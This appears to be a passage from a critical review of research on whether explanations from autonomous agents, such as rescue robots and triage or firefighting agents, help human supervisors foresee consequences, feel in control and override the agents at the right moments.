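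*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a way for agents to explain chains of consequences. The researchers first asked 30 people to explain how agents behaved in StarCraft II, a strategy game. Many of their 240 explanations mentioned a future action that depended on the present one, such as building barracks to train soldiers.

The method combines three parts. A hand-drawn causal graph shows which actions affect which parts of the game and how these lead to the goal. A decision tree imitates the agent's policy and supplies the reasons for its choice. A neural network, trained on the agent's past behaviour, predicts which later action the current one enables. An agent might then explain that it is training soldiers because it has fewer than the 18 it needs, and that having more will let it attack.

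In the main test, 90 people watched agents in three game scenarios. Each person got no explanation in one scenario, an ordinary causal explanation in another, and an explanation that included the enabled action in the remaining one. In the battle and rescue scenarios, they predicted what the agent would do next. In the joint building task, they chose what they should do next to help the agent.

In the building task, 81% of answers were correct when the explanation included the enabled action, compared with 50% with ordinary causal explanations and 46% with no explanation. In the rescue, the figures were 80%, 71% and 62%. Explanations that included the enabled action were reliably better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but reliably better than ordinary causal explanations only in the building task.

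That task is the closest to the rescue leader's problem because people had to choose a useful action of their own. But they chose the next step and could not stop or redirect the agent, so the scores measure how well they understood the agent's plan, not whether they would intervene in time.

If an arrow is missing from the graph, the explanation will omit that consequence, and the researchers acknowledge that drawing such graphs by hand may be infeasible in larger settings. The decision tree is another source of error. In six test tasks, it matched the agent's actual choices between 68% and 97% of the time, so some explanations would give reasons for an action the agent would not have taken. The explanations also name the later action but not when it would happen or how likely it is, so a leader would still need another method to forecast those.

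### Finding out what would change the agent's choice

A leader may know what will happen but not how to change it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn a world model, which predicts how the world will look after an action. It adds a reverse world model, trained on the same experience in reverse order. When the user names the action they wanted, the reverse model generates an image of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to choose that action. The rescue robot might show a picture of the corridor with its door open, and the leader could then send someone to open the door.

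They tested these pictures online with 70 people. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. They then chose the cause from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots of the agent at work. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, what the agent had expected.

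| What had gone wrong | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The explanation group also reported more trust, more satisfaction and a lower workload, and took about as long as the others. The improvement in accuracy is large, but the comparison group received less information, so the study can't show that these pictures work better than another kind of explanation. Singh and colleagues also deliberately trained the agents to cope badly with change, so that they would fail in a simple setting.

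The study measured whether people could diagnose a failure after it happened. Participants saw pictures of the past state the agent had needed, and they did not have to foresee a consequence or correct the agent. The forward half of the world model could produce pictures of the future, but participants did not see any.

Explanations from a learned world model are least reliable in situations the agent rarely met in training. Singh and colleagues note that such models can also lose accuracy about parts of the environment that don't matter to the agent's own policy. This is a serious weakness when forecasting the effects of an intervention, because a person usually intervenes to make the agent do something it would not otherwise do.

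### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

If designers write the planning model themselves, the agent can calculate a plan's consequences in terms people already use. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) presents a method Garlan developed with Roykrong Sukkerd and Reid Simmons. In the main example, a robot crossing a building has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private offices. Its plan takes five minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions, and is somewhat intrusive. To find an alternative worth mentioning, the planner sets a stricter limit on one goal, such as travel time, and looks for the best plan within that limit. The robot then explains that it could arrive in four minutes, but with 0.4 expected collisions and much more intrusion, and that it didn't consider the time saved worthwhile.

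In a test with 99 people, each participant received a set of priorities and judged whether the robot's plan best fit those priorities. In half of the scenarios it didn't. Everyone learned the plan's expected consequences, and 49 people also learned about the alternative and why the robot had rejected it. Their odds of judging correctly were 3.8 times as high as the others' (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12), and they were more confident. Participants who learned only about the plan tended to agree with the robot.

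This is evidence that knowing a plan's consequences is not enough to spot a bad plan. The result does not show which part of the longer explanation helped, because the same sentences described the alternative and revealed the robot's priorities. The test measured whether people judged correctly, which they must do to override a robot correctly, but nobody overrode the robot and how quickly people decided had no effect on the outcome.

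In a later version, users can ask about their own alternatives. The planner treats the question as a constraint, such as "wait until somebody moves the obstacle", makes a new plan that obeys it, and explains how it differs from the original. A leader could ask in the same way what would happen if the robot searched until minute 10 and then went to the stairwell. The answers depend on the designers' figures for time and collisions, and on whether the designers included every goal the user cares about.

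### Checking every future, and deciding whether to explain

A probabilistic model checker accounts for all the futures a model allows, whereas simulation only samples them. Given a model of the building, it could calculate the probability that the fire reaches the stairwell before minute 20. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), the model checker PRISM checks plans produced by a language model by calculating lower and upper bounds on how badly each plan could do on each requirement. The system accepts a plan only if the less favourable bound is good enough. An agent using such bounds in its explanations could tell the leader that the risk is "at most 15%".

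The guarantee applies only to the model, so if the model contains the wrong rate of spread, the calculated risk will be wrong even though the calculation is exact. Models also grow quickly. Twenty rooms, each either on fire or not, give more than a million combinations before the model includes the robot's position. One way to save time is to check many scenarios in advance and train a faster program to predict the results.

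In *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) apply this kind of reasoning to the choice of whether to give an explanation. They study a system that adapts on its own while a human operator supervises it and steps in when a decision looks questionable. An explanation may help the operator, but it delays action and may still lead to a bad judgement. They therefore describe each explanation by its content, effect and cost, and the system calculates whether giving it would improve the overall result.

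Garlan and Schmerl (2020), in *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, illustrate the approach with a news website that may be under attack from a flood of traffic. The system decides whether to give an explanation based on what it knows about the operator's ability and the resources needed to produce one. Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems*, evaluated the framework on a realistic industrial control system.

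In the stairwell example, one extra minute of reading can change whether an explanation is worth giving. Suppose that, without an explanation, the leader has a 40% chance of redirecting the robot at once and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. An explanation raises the chance of the order to 80%, but the leader has to read it first. If that takes two minutes, the benefit of the order falls from 1.5 to 0.94 and the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.75, so the explanation is worth giving. If it takes three minutes, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.53, and the team would do better without it.

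The calculation requires estimating how the explanation will change the leader's behaviour, which is harder than estimating reading time. If the chance that the leader gives the order rises only to 60%, even the two-minute explanation does more harm than good.

*Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes COMPASS, a system that uses model checking to choose the prompt from which a language model writes an explanation for a particular user. Its scoring makes a different assumption, that a poorly suited explanation is better than none. This is reasonable when the reader has time, but safety at the stairwell falls by seven percentage points for every minute the rescue leader spends reading.

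## Does explaining delayed effects help people foresee events and feel in control?

A small study of hospital triage led to the proposal that agents should explain delayed consequences so that people feel more in control. An experiment designed to test this proposal found that explanations improved people's foresight but did not change their sense of control. Both findings are uncertain because participants had no way to intervene and the foresight test partly required them to repeat what the robot had just told them.

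### The triage study

Van der Waa and colleagues asked seven health professionals to sort patients in a simulated pandemic with too few hospital beds, sending each one to intensive care, to an ordinary ward, or home. Four had done triage as volunteers for organizations such as the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. Patients got sicker while they waited, so slow decisions also did harm.

Each professional first sorted 16 patients alone and then worked with a software agent in three team designs, always in the order shown here.

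| Team design | Who decides | When the person's influence takes effect | Can the person overrule the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The person, after seeing the agent's advice | At once | Yes, because the agent decides nothing |
| Divided work | The agent for some patients, the person for the rest | At once for the person's own patients, later for the values the agent applies | Yes, by taking a patient back |
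| Autonomy | The agent, using values the person set beforehand | Later | No |

In the last two designs, the person first answered a short questionnaire about whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect a patient's priority, and the agent applied those answers. The agent gave each patient one to three points for symptom severity and added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each stated priority. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 qualified for the ward.

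In an invented example, a doctor answers two general questions by giving priority to medical workers and to parents, and finds out later which patients this favours. A nurse with children and average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 and qualifies for intensive care. A shopkeeper with the same symptoms and no children scores 2 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.5 and qualifies only for the ward.

The professionals felt in control when they made every decision themselves. When the work was divided between them and the agent, they felt some control, although most found it hard to keep track of the agent's patients as well as their own. With the autonomous agent, they felt no control and less responsibility for the patients than in the other designs. Two accepted that the agent was following their stated values, but this did not make them feel in control. Six of the seven liked the autonomous design least,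 and the seventh wanted it only if they could overrule the agent.

These findings come mainly from interviews. The researchers also had participants rate statements about things like time pressure and responsibility, but used the ratings only to prompt further questions.

The agents explained how confident they were, which facts had counted most, or why they preferred one option to another. The professionals rarely used these explanations during the task, mainly because they felt short of time. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Yet afterwards they all called the explanations useful. People's opinion of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether they will read it during a task.

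Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that people's sense of control depends on how soon they see the effects of their control. They suggested that when these effects are delayed, the agent could explain them in advance, for instance by simulating how it will behave. They hoped this would make people feel more in control and help them judge whether an instruction would have the effect they wanted. The second benefit matters more to a rescue leader, because a leader can feel fully in control of a robot even when it is heading for the wrong place.

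### Delay, autonomy or the missing override?

The professionals may have felt so little control over the autonomous agent for reasons other than delay. They could not overrule it, and it made decisions faster than they could follow. They also always worked with this agent last, so tiredness or the contrast with the earlier designs may have affected their answers.

The divided-work design helps separate these causes. Its agent used the same questionnaire answers, so their effects were delayed there too. Participants still felt some control, and all of them valued being able to overrule how the agent divided the patients. This suggests that the lack of an override caused much of the low sense of control in the other design. Delay may also have contributed, since nobody felt that filling in the questionnaire gave them control in either design.

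Other research shows that automation can weaken the sense of control even when people still give the final command. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had people supervise a simulated aircraft with different levels of automation. According to a review, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, when an alarm warned of a conflict with other traffic, participants chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. The four levels differed in how much of this work was automated. After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between pressing the button and seeing whether the manoeuvre had worked.

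Such estimates indirectly measure how much control people feel. People tend to perceive a deliberate action and its result as closer together in time than they are, and this effect fades when they do not feel responsible for the result. In the aircraft task, participants estimated longer intervals as the level of automation rose. Berberian and colleagues also found that the estimates were related to participants' reports of their own control.

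Giving an instruction may also feel different from acting oneself. In two experiments in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), people gave a computer a command, which it then carried out. Their time estimates showed a feeling of control over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. When asked directly, however, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their command had been specific.

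The value questionnaire in the triage study was a very general command. A doctor who says that parents should have priority has not chosen a particular parent, and might feel little control over the choice even if the agent made it a second later. An explanation that links the answer to a named patient could strengthen the doctor's judgement of having caused the decision, but it might not strengthen the more immediate feeling of control. Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that prompt people to reflect on their responsibility, because the immediate feeling is unreliable.

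In the triage study, the advice agent displayed each patient's chance of survival under each kind of care. This resembled a consequence explanation because it forecast the result of each decision. Participants said these figures helped them cope with the time pressure, and five missed having them after moving to the divided-work design. Participants used these short forecasts even though the same time pressure led them to skip longer texts.

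This result is encouraging for consequence explanations, but the forecast concerned a decision participants were about to make themselves. The result does not show that a forecast would restore control over decisions they had already handed to an agent. The figures were also quicker to read than sentences, so their brevity may have mattered as much as their content.

### The same teams with more participants

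In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested the three team designs on 21 people without medical training. Participants first worked alone, then with the agent in each of the three designs, in random order. They had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for each group of 16 patients. The researchers measured how much control participants felt they had, which they call subjective control, as well as two other kinds of control and the outcome.

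| Measure | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Ratings of four statements about the task | No reliable difference between conditions (χ² = 6.17 with 3 degrees of freedom, 19 people) |
| Normative control | Share of decisions that followed the triage guidelines, as judged by an experienced ambulance nurse | 54% overall; highest with divided work, lowest when people worked alone (F = 18.79, p < 0.05) |
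| Moral control | Agreement of decisions with the person's stated values, from −1 to 1 | Averages from −0.22 to 0.12, with no reliable difference between conditions |
| Outcome | Patients alive after one simulated day | Most survivors with advice or divided work (F = 33.7, p < 0.01) |

The professionals had felt less in control under the autonomous agent, but that effect did not clearly reappear. When shown four of their team's decisions again, participants were also about equally content with them in every condition. Yet the autonomous agent followed the guidelines less often than the other two teams did, and fewer of its patients survived. The researchers would have missed these differences if they had measured only felt control.

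The paper's abstract says that participants "were able to exercise more control" with advice or divided work. Their better compliance with guidelines supports this, but their ratings of felt control do not. The conclusion goes further and calls the measures of subjective control sensitive enough to detect differences between the designs. However, the differences it cites are in how believable, engaging and morally demanding people found the task. These don't show whether people felt in control, since someone can find a task dull and still feel in control of it.

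The questionnaire on control may also have measured it poorly. Its four statements covered keeping an overview, time pressure, making appropriate decisions and distributing care well, but not whether people felt able to influence the agent. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that someone could feel little control over the agent and still think it had distributed care well. With only 19 complete sets of answers, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

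The near-zero scores for moral control may also mean that setting values in advance gave people very little control. In this version of the simulation, one stated value could change a patient's score by at most 0.2 points, while one step in symptom severity changed it by a full point. Even the autonomous agent, which was designed to follow each person's values, scored −0.14 for agreement with them. The researchers suspect that their short questionnaire failed to capture what people valued. Either way, an accurate explanation might have shown participants that their answers would change very few decisions, which would have improved their understanding but probably lowered their sense of control.

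The study also shows that foresight is hard to score. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that some participants learned to look ahead, for example by sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed free for someone sicker. The nurse had judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left, so a participant who kept a bed free could lose marks for the decision that saved the most lives. The researchers could not establish how often participants looked ahead in this way or whether it worked.

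### Testing explanations in a rescue task

Neither triage study compared people who received consequence explanations with people who did not. Zhang (2022) made that comparison in a simulated rescue after a disaster, in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology titled *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*. Zhang expected explanations to help people foresee what would happen next, and expected better foresight to make them feel more in control.

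To choose the explanations, Zhang first interviewed one part-time firefighter with urban search and rescue experience, who ranked five kinds of explanation on seven questions. A consequence explanation combined with a counterfactual one ranked first on four questions, including those about feeling in control and predicting the robot's behavior. The combination ranked last for ease of understanding, where a consequence explanation alone ranked first. Zhang chose the combination for the experiment. One person's ranking is a reasonable starting point for a design, but it can't show that firefighters in general would benefit.

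Four people then piloted the task and answered every question about the current situation correctly, which showed that it was too easy. Zhang made the robot faster, added victims and hid their details until the participant moved the mouse over them. These changes made the scores more informative but left participants less time to read.

The main experiment had 34 participants, recruited on the university campus and through personal contacts. Only half received explanations. Each participant played the leader of a rescue team and began by ranking five characteristics of victims: gender, age, level of injury, difficulty of reaching them and difficulty of rescuing them. The robot chose whom to rescue by comparing victims on the highest-ranked characteristic, moving to the next one if they were tied.

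For example, suppose the leader ranks injury first, with the worst injured to be saved first, and difficulty to reach second. Victim A is badly hurt and hard to reach, while victim B has a minor injury and is close by. The robot's explanation would run roughly as follows:

"Based on your values, I will rescue A because of the level of injury. If you had swapped injury and difficulty to reach, I would have rescued B."

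The first sentence is the consequence explanation. It helps the leader predict what the ranking will make the robot do next, but it does not cover when A will be safe or whether B will survive the wait. A rescue leader at minute 5 needs to forecast those later outcomes, so Zhang tested a narrow version of the idea.

Participants watched three rounds of rescues. After each round, the simulation paused and they answered questions about one level of situation awareness, either what was happening, why it was happening, or what would happen next. At the end, they rated five statements about control on a scale from 1 to 5.

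The group with explanations scored 40.2% on the questions about the future, compared with 26.5% for the group without (p = 0.036). The group with explanations also had a higher average across all three levels, at 41.0% compared with 30.4% (p = 0.029). The two groups felt almost equally in control, with scores of 3.10 with explanations and 3.12 without (p = 0.87).

The 17 people who had received explanations also compared the two halves of the explanation. They were split almost evenly on which was easier to understand and which better helped them predict the robot. Fourteen preferred the counterfactual half for understanding causes, and 11 thought it better showed that the robot had understood their values. A test on their overall scores found no reliable difference (p = 0.27). Some participants had not read the counterfactual half during the task and judged it from the text in the questionnaire,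 so these preferences are weak evidence of which explanation would help someone under pressure.

### Did people foresee more?

The questions about the future are in the thesis's appendix, and some of them were much easier for the group with explanations.

| Question | Chance of guessing correctly | Did the explanation contain the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Which victim will the robot rescue next? | 1 in 3 | Yes |
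| Why that victim? | 1 in 6 | Yes |
| How many seconds will it take to reach the victim, rescue them and bring them back? | Close to zero | No |
| What would the robot do if a named victim were, for example, more badly injured? (three questions) | 1 in 3 for each | Not directly |

Each group of 17 people gave 102 answers to these six questions. The percentages correspond to 41 correct answers with explanations and 27 without, a difference of 14. The first two questions make up 34 of each group's answers, so the whole difference could come from explanations that put the answers to those two questions on the screen shortly beforehand. Zhang does not give the results for each question, so it is impossible to tell.

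This would still be some benefit, because a leader who reads that the robot will rescue A next knows something useful about the near future. But projection normally requires much more than repeating a sentence. The three questions about changed victims are a better test, because participants had to apply their ranking to a new case. Improvement on those questions would be good evidence that the explanations had taught people how the robot decides.

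Both groups also did badly. Guessing every answer would get about 1.5 of the six questions right (25%). The group without explanations averaged 1.6, and the group with them averaged 2.4. Even when the robot told them what it would do, participants got most of the questions about the future wrong, which fits their complaints that they had too little time to read.

The statistical evidence is also modest. Zhang compared the groups on five scores, and a p-value of 0.036 would not be significant after a strict correction for five comparisons. Zhang had expected the projection level to improve, which makes the result more believable than a difference picked out afterwards, but the study still needs to be repeated with more people.

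### Why did felt control stay the same?

The most obvious reason is that participants could not act on the explanations. Once the robot set off, they could not change their ranking or send the robot to another victim. Six mentioned a lack of participation, and one complained that "all I could do was to observe the robot's actions". Being told that the robot is about to make a mistake may even make people feel more helpless if they cannot intervene.

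Some participants did not take in the explanations. Four said they had missed information during the task, and others did not finish the text. One found it hard to watch the robot and the explanations at the same time because they were too far apart on the screen. The experiment therefore tested the effect of displaying explanations, which is a realistic question for designers, but it can't show the effect of reading them.

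The sample was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations on experienced control, calculated from the averages and spread of the scores, runs from about −0.45 to +0.41 points on the five-point scale. The data are therefore compatible with a noticeable improvement or a similar decline, although Zhang concludes that explanations do not affect experienced control.

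Zhang did find that people with higher projection scores, which measure foresight, tended to report more control (r = 0.42, p = 0.015). In an analysis that also included explanations and how often people played computer games, a projection score 10 points higher was associated with 0.17 points more felt control. If better foresight caused that difference, the explanations' 13.7-point improvement in projection should have raised felt control by about 0.23 points. That is well within the confidence interval, so the unchanged average does not refute Zhang's theory.

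The link only weakly supports the theory, though, because two of the control statements overlap with foresight. One was "The robot's rescue choice matches what I thought", which people should agree with more often if they predict the robot correctly. Another was about whether it was easy to keep an overview of the task. Only one of the five statements was directly about control over the system. A person could score higher on both measures by following the task more closely. Frequent players of computer games reported more control than others (3.44 against 2.96), perhaps because they found it easier to keep up.

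People's sense of control also depends on whether they like the result. One participant who received no explanations felt in control because the robot's rescues matched the values they had set. In the triage study, however, professionals did not feel that the value questionnaire gave them control, even when they recognised their values in the agent's decisions. They had just worked with two designs that let them decide or overrule the agent, while Zhang's participants had nothing to compare their experience with.

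People can feel more in control even when they have less control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment in which people played a game that involved moving a dot with delayed controls. Players felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command. They had less influence over the dot, but it went where they wanted.

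Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations increase people's sense of control, which makes them more willing to accept an automated system. They also acknowledge that this sense can be an illusion. The illusion might keep an operator engaged, but they note that creating it on purpose raises an ethical problem. A rescue leader who already feels in control may also miss the last useful moment to redirect the robot.

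### What a fair test would need

A fair test would let people redirect the robot throughout the task, and some orders would help only if given before the danger is visible. It would also compare short and long effect delays. Zhang's robot reached victims within about 20 seconds, and everyone experienced the same conditions. Without comparing delays, nobody can tell whether explanations solve a problem caused by delay or just help people understand robots.

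The comparison group should also receive a message of the same length about the current situation, such as the temperature on each floor, rather than no explanation. Other participants should receive either the consequence explanation or the counterfactual one, because Zhang combined the two, which makes it impossible to know which one had an effect. All participants need enough time to read their message, and the researchers should check that they have read it.

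Questions that measure foresight should require people to reason from the explanation rather than just repeat it. Suppose the robot says that the fire will reach the stairwell at minute 20 and that a new order takes 12 minutes to take effect. A good question would be "What will the stairwell look like at minute 20 if the leader gives the order at minute 10?" The robot has not stated the answer, but a leader who understands the delay can work out that help will arrive two minutes too late.

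Researchers would then need to record what people do and when. The test should also include fires that the robot is right to ignore, so people don't score well just by intervening more often. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) combines objective and subjective indicators of control and applies them to firefighting tasks in which people can take over decisions.

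Researchers should ask participants how much control they felt before revealing the outcome, since a good outcome can make people believe they had more influence than they did. They should also ask about the ability to change the robot's behaviour separately from comfort, responsibility and ease of keeping an overview.

Such a test would need far more people than Zhang's 17. If explanations raise felt control by the 0.23 points that Zhang's figures suggest, an experiment would need roughly 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Testing whether explanations help more when the delay is longer would take even more people, because it means comparing two small differences.

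## Does explaining consequences change when people take over a decision?

People overrule an AI agent more often when it explains the possible consequences of a decision, but the evidence that they overrule it in the right cases is weak. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this with 72 people in a simulated fire. Participants could take decisions away from their robot, unlike those in Zhang's rescue task, who could only watch theirs.

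### Two robots and three kinds of explanation

Each participant supervised a robot as it searched a burning building of 14 offices for victims. The building would collapse after 150 minutes of game time, which took 15 minutes in reality. Four kinds of decision came up:

- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fires
- whether to put out the fire or evacuate first, when the robot found mildly injured people in a burning office
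- whether to send in firefighters to look for the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim.

The first is much like the rescue leader's choice between searching the third floor and defending the stairwell.

For each decision, the robot announced whether it would decide itself or leave the decision to the participant. The participant could reverse this by taking over a decision the robot had kept or giving back one it had left to them. Each participant worked with a cautious robot, which left 71% of decisions to the participant, and a more autonomous one, which left 19%. Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the two.

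The robot's message always covered the situation, the options, who would decide, and a score for how morally sensitive the decision was. One group saw only this message. Another also saw a feature attribution, a chart of how much each fact added to the score. The remaining group saw the message plus the possible good and bad consequences of both options, laid out to look as similar to the chart as possible.

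The researchers wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment, using their knowledge of the game. They knew, for example, that putting out an office fire before evacuating sometimes led to falling iron blocking the exit, and that evacuating first sometimes let the fire grow.

The explanations covered the outcomes of the two options but not the outcome of taking over. A participant could learn what might happen if firefighters went in, but still had to judge whether the robot was likely to make the right choice.

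### How the robot scores moral sensitivity

A decision is morally sensitive if it can affect someone's welfare, rights or values. The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. To build the scale, Verhagen and colleagues asked expert firefighters in Rotterdam which facts mattered most for each kind of decision. They then had 54 people rate example situations and say which changes would have altered their ratings. They fitted one equation for each kind of decision to the resulting 1,153 data points.

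The equation for choosing between searching and fighting the fires is:

sensitivity = 0.37 + victims + 0.002 × minutes until collapse + 0.39 if the source of the fire is unknown

The victims term is 0 if nobody is inside, 3.74 if the number is unknown, 4.63 for one person and 4.65 for several. If the building will stand for another 60 minutes, and nobody knows how many people are inside or where the fire started, the score is 0.37 + 3.74 + 0.12 + 0.39 = 4.62.

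The cautious robot handed over any decision that scored above 3.5, and the autonomous robot handed over any that scored above 5.0. The table shows what each robot would do with 60 minutes left and an unknown source.

| Victims inside | Score | Cautious robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | Decides | Decides |
| Unknown | 4.62 | Hands over | Decides |
| One | 5.51 | Hands over | Hands over |

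The thresholds lie on either side of 4.2. The 54 people had also rated how comfortable they would be if the robot made each decision, and a line fitted to their ratings was on the uncomfortable side for scores above 4.2. By that standard, a participant should take over the decision that scores 4.62, which the autonomous robot keeps.

In this equation, the score depends on how serious the choice is and hardly at all on how urgent it is. The score falls by only 0.1 when 10 minutes are left instead of 60. A rescue leader could tell from a score of 4.62 that the choice matters, but not that the order has to go out by minute 8.

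The time left before collapse affects the score much more when the robot finds a critically injured victim. If the building is hotter than the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source of the fire, the score is 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until collapse. With 40 minutes left, the score is 4.47 and the autonomous robot decides whether to send in firefighters. With 25 minutes left, the score is 5.22 and it asks the participant. A person who relies on this robot to ask therefore gets such decisions only when little time remains.

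### What people did

Before the experiment, Verhagen and colleagues registered their predictions that people who saw consequences would override the autonomous robot more often and would have more meaningful human control over both robots. The results at least partly support the first prediction, but they don't support the second.

| Measure | People who saw consequences, compared with the other groups |
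|---|---|
| Overriding the robot's choice of who decides | More often than either group (p < 0.05 for each comparison) |
| Stated agreement with the robot's choice of who decides | No reliable difference |
| Trust in the robot's ability and morals | No reliable difference (p = 0.25 and 0.26) |
| Composite score for meaningful human control | No reliable difference (p = 0.17) |
| Share of victims rescued | No reliable difference (p = 0.14) |

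People who saw explanations of consequences overrode the robot more often but did not say they disagreed with it more, so a survey alone would not have detected the effect.

The extra overrides were mainly takeovers, in which participants took over a decision the robot had kept. Overall, the kind of explanation was only weakly associated with what people did (Cramér's V = 0.086, where 0 means no association and 1 is the maximum). That value and the test result (χ² = 27.90, p < 0.0001) imply a sample of about 1,900 decisions, which is large enough for even a slight association to be statistically significant.

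This calculation probably overstates the certainty of the effect, because it treats all 1,900 decisions as independent although each participant made or supervised about 26 of them. The comparison in the table avoids this problem by using one override rate per person and robot, and it gives a much less extreme p-value. The calculation probably also understates the size of the effect among decisions that people could take over, because it includes many that the robot had already handed over.

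With the autonomous robot, people who saw consequences took over a growing share of decisions as the sensitivity score rose above 4.1. The share stayed roughly flat in the other two groups. With the cautious robot, the three groups differed only slightly, as expected, since it had already handed over every decision above 3.5.

This pattern is encouraging because people ought to step in more when more is at stake. But it comes from inspecting a graph whose points cover about 25 decisions on average, and some as few as 12. Verhagen and colleagues tested whether the explanations affected overrides of the two robots differently and found no reliable difference (p = 0.22).

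### More takeovers or better ones?

An explanation can double the number of takeovers without improving them. In their 2024 focus group with five experts on meaningful human control, Verhagen and colleagues discussed two rates that separate the two:

hit rate = right takeovers ÷ all decisions the person should have taken over

true discovery rate = right takeovers ÷ all takeovers

In this invented example, the robot keeps 20 decisions, of which a person should take over five.

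| | Right takeovers (out of 5) | Needless takeovers (out of 15) | Hit rate | True discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without consequences | 1 | 2 | 20% | 33% |
| With consequences, if people judge better | 3 | 3 | 60% | 50% |
| With consequences, if people are just more anxious | 1 | 5 | 20% | 17% |

Explaining consequences raises the number of takeovers from three to six in both cases, but only the better judges take over more of the decisions that needed a person.

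Two of the experts argued that meaningful human control depends on the hit rate (the share of necessary takeovers that people make) and not on the true discovery rate (the share of takeovers that were necessary). They reasoned that someone who steps in needlessly is still paying attention and taking responsibility, whereas someone who fails to step in leaves a moral decision to a robot that has misjudged it. This makes sense if people have enough attention for every decision, but when they don't, a needless takeover can cause a miss elsewhere. For example, a rescue leader who spends three minutes on a routine decision about an empty office may miss the last moment to save the stairwell.

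In the 2025 experiment, explaining consequences seems to have increased both right and needless takeovers. Most of the additional takeovers at scores above 4.1 were right by the study's standard. But people who saw consequences also took over more decisions at most lower scores, where takeovers were classed as needless. Every takeover from the cautious robot was needless by this standard, because that robot kept only decisions that scored 3.5 or less. Verhagen and colleagues do not report the two rates separately for each explanation, so it is unclear whether the true discovery rate rose or fell.

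People missed most of the decisions they should have taken over. Across all three groups, participants took over an average of 27% of the decisions scored 4.2 or higher that the autonomous robot kept for itself. This rate varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

Lowering the robot's threshold is a more dependable remedy, because the robot then hands over such decisions without anyone having to notice them. The robot's level of autonomy had a larger effect on overrides than the explanations did (effect sizes of 0.63 and 0.34), and Verhagen and colleagues recommend both involving people more and explaining consequences. However, people then have more decisions to make and so more work, which Verhagen and colleagues think is why felt control was more often the weakest part of the control score with the cautious robot.

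The standard for a correct takeover is debatable. The threshold of 4.2 is based on when people in a survey stopped feeling comfortable with a robot deciding, so it does not show when people start to decide better than the robot. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that no objective standard exists for when a person should decide.

A participant who took over a decision scoring 4.5 would have earned credit for a correct takeover even if they then made a worse choice than the robot would have made. This could easily have happened, because both robots followed firefighting guidelines as far as possible and most participants were laypeople. To find out whether takeovers helped, researchers would have to compare each choice a person made, and its consequences, with the choice the robot would have made and its consequences.

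### Why the control score and the rescues did not change

The composite control score could easily have missed an improvement in takeovers, because it equals the lowest of its five parts. Each part runs from 0 to 1:

- felt control, from a questionnaire based on the one in the triage study
- awareness of the situation, from questions asked during two pauses in the task
- understanding of the robot, from further questions during the same pauses
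- correct use of interventions, judged by the 4.2 standard
- understanding of one's moral responsibility, from two questions after the task.

In a hypothetical case, a participant scores 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.8 on the five parts. The control score is the lowest of these, 0.45, which is the score for understanding of the robot. If explanations of consequences raised this participant's use of interventions from 0.5 to 0.9, the control score would still be 0.45.

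There is a good argument for scoring control by its weakest part. Someone who understands a robot perfectly but has no time to stop it is not in control, and an average would hide that. But such a score responds only to changes in the weakest part. In the experiment, that was understanding of the robot in 39% of cases and use of interventions in only 10%, so better takeovers could have raised few people's scores.

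In the 2024 focus group, one expert said that combining the parts into a final score throws information away, and the other four agreed that the separate scores are more informative. The 2025 paper tests the effect of explanations only on the final score, though it reports how often each part was the weakest. Use of interventions was the weakest part in 4% of cases with consequences explained, 10% with feature attributions and 16% with no extra information.

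This might mean that people who saw consequences intervened better. However, the percentages represent only 2, 5 and 8 cases, and a part can stop being the weakest because another one gets worse. Felt control was the weakest part more often among people who saw consequences (24%) than in the other groups (17% and 16%). Verhagen and colleagues suggest that the extra takeovers made the task more demanding.

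The study cannot show whether people who read the consequences foresaw more, or whether better foresight led them to take over. Some of the questions asked during the pauses were about what would happen next, but the study counted the answers toward the scores for awareness and understanding instead of scoring foresight separately.

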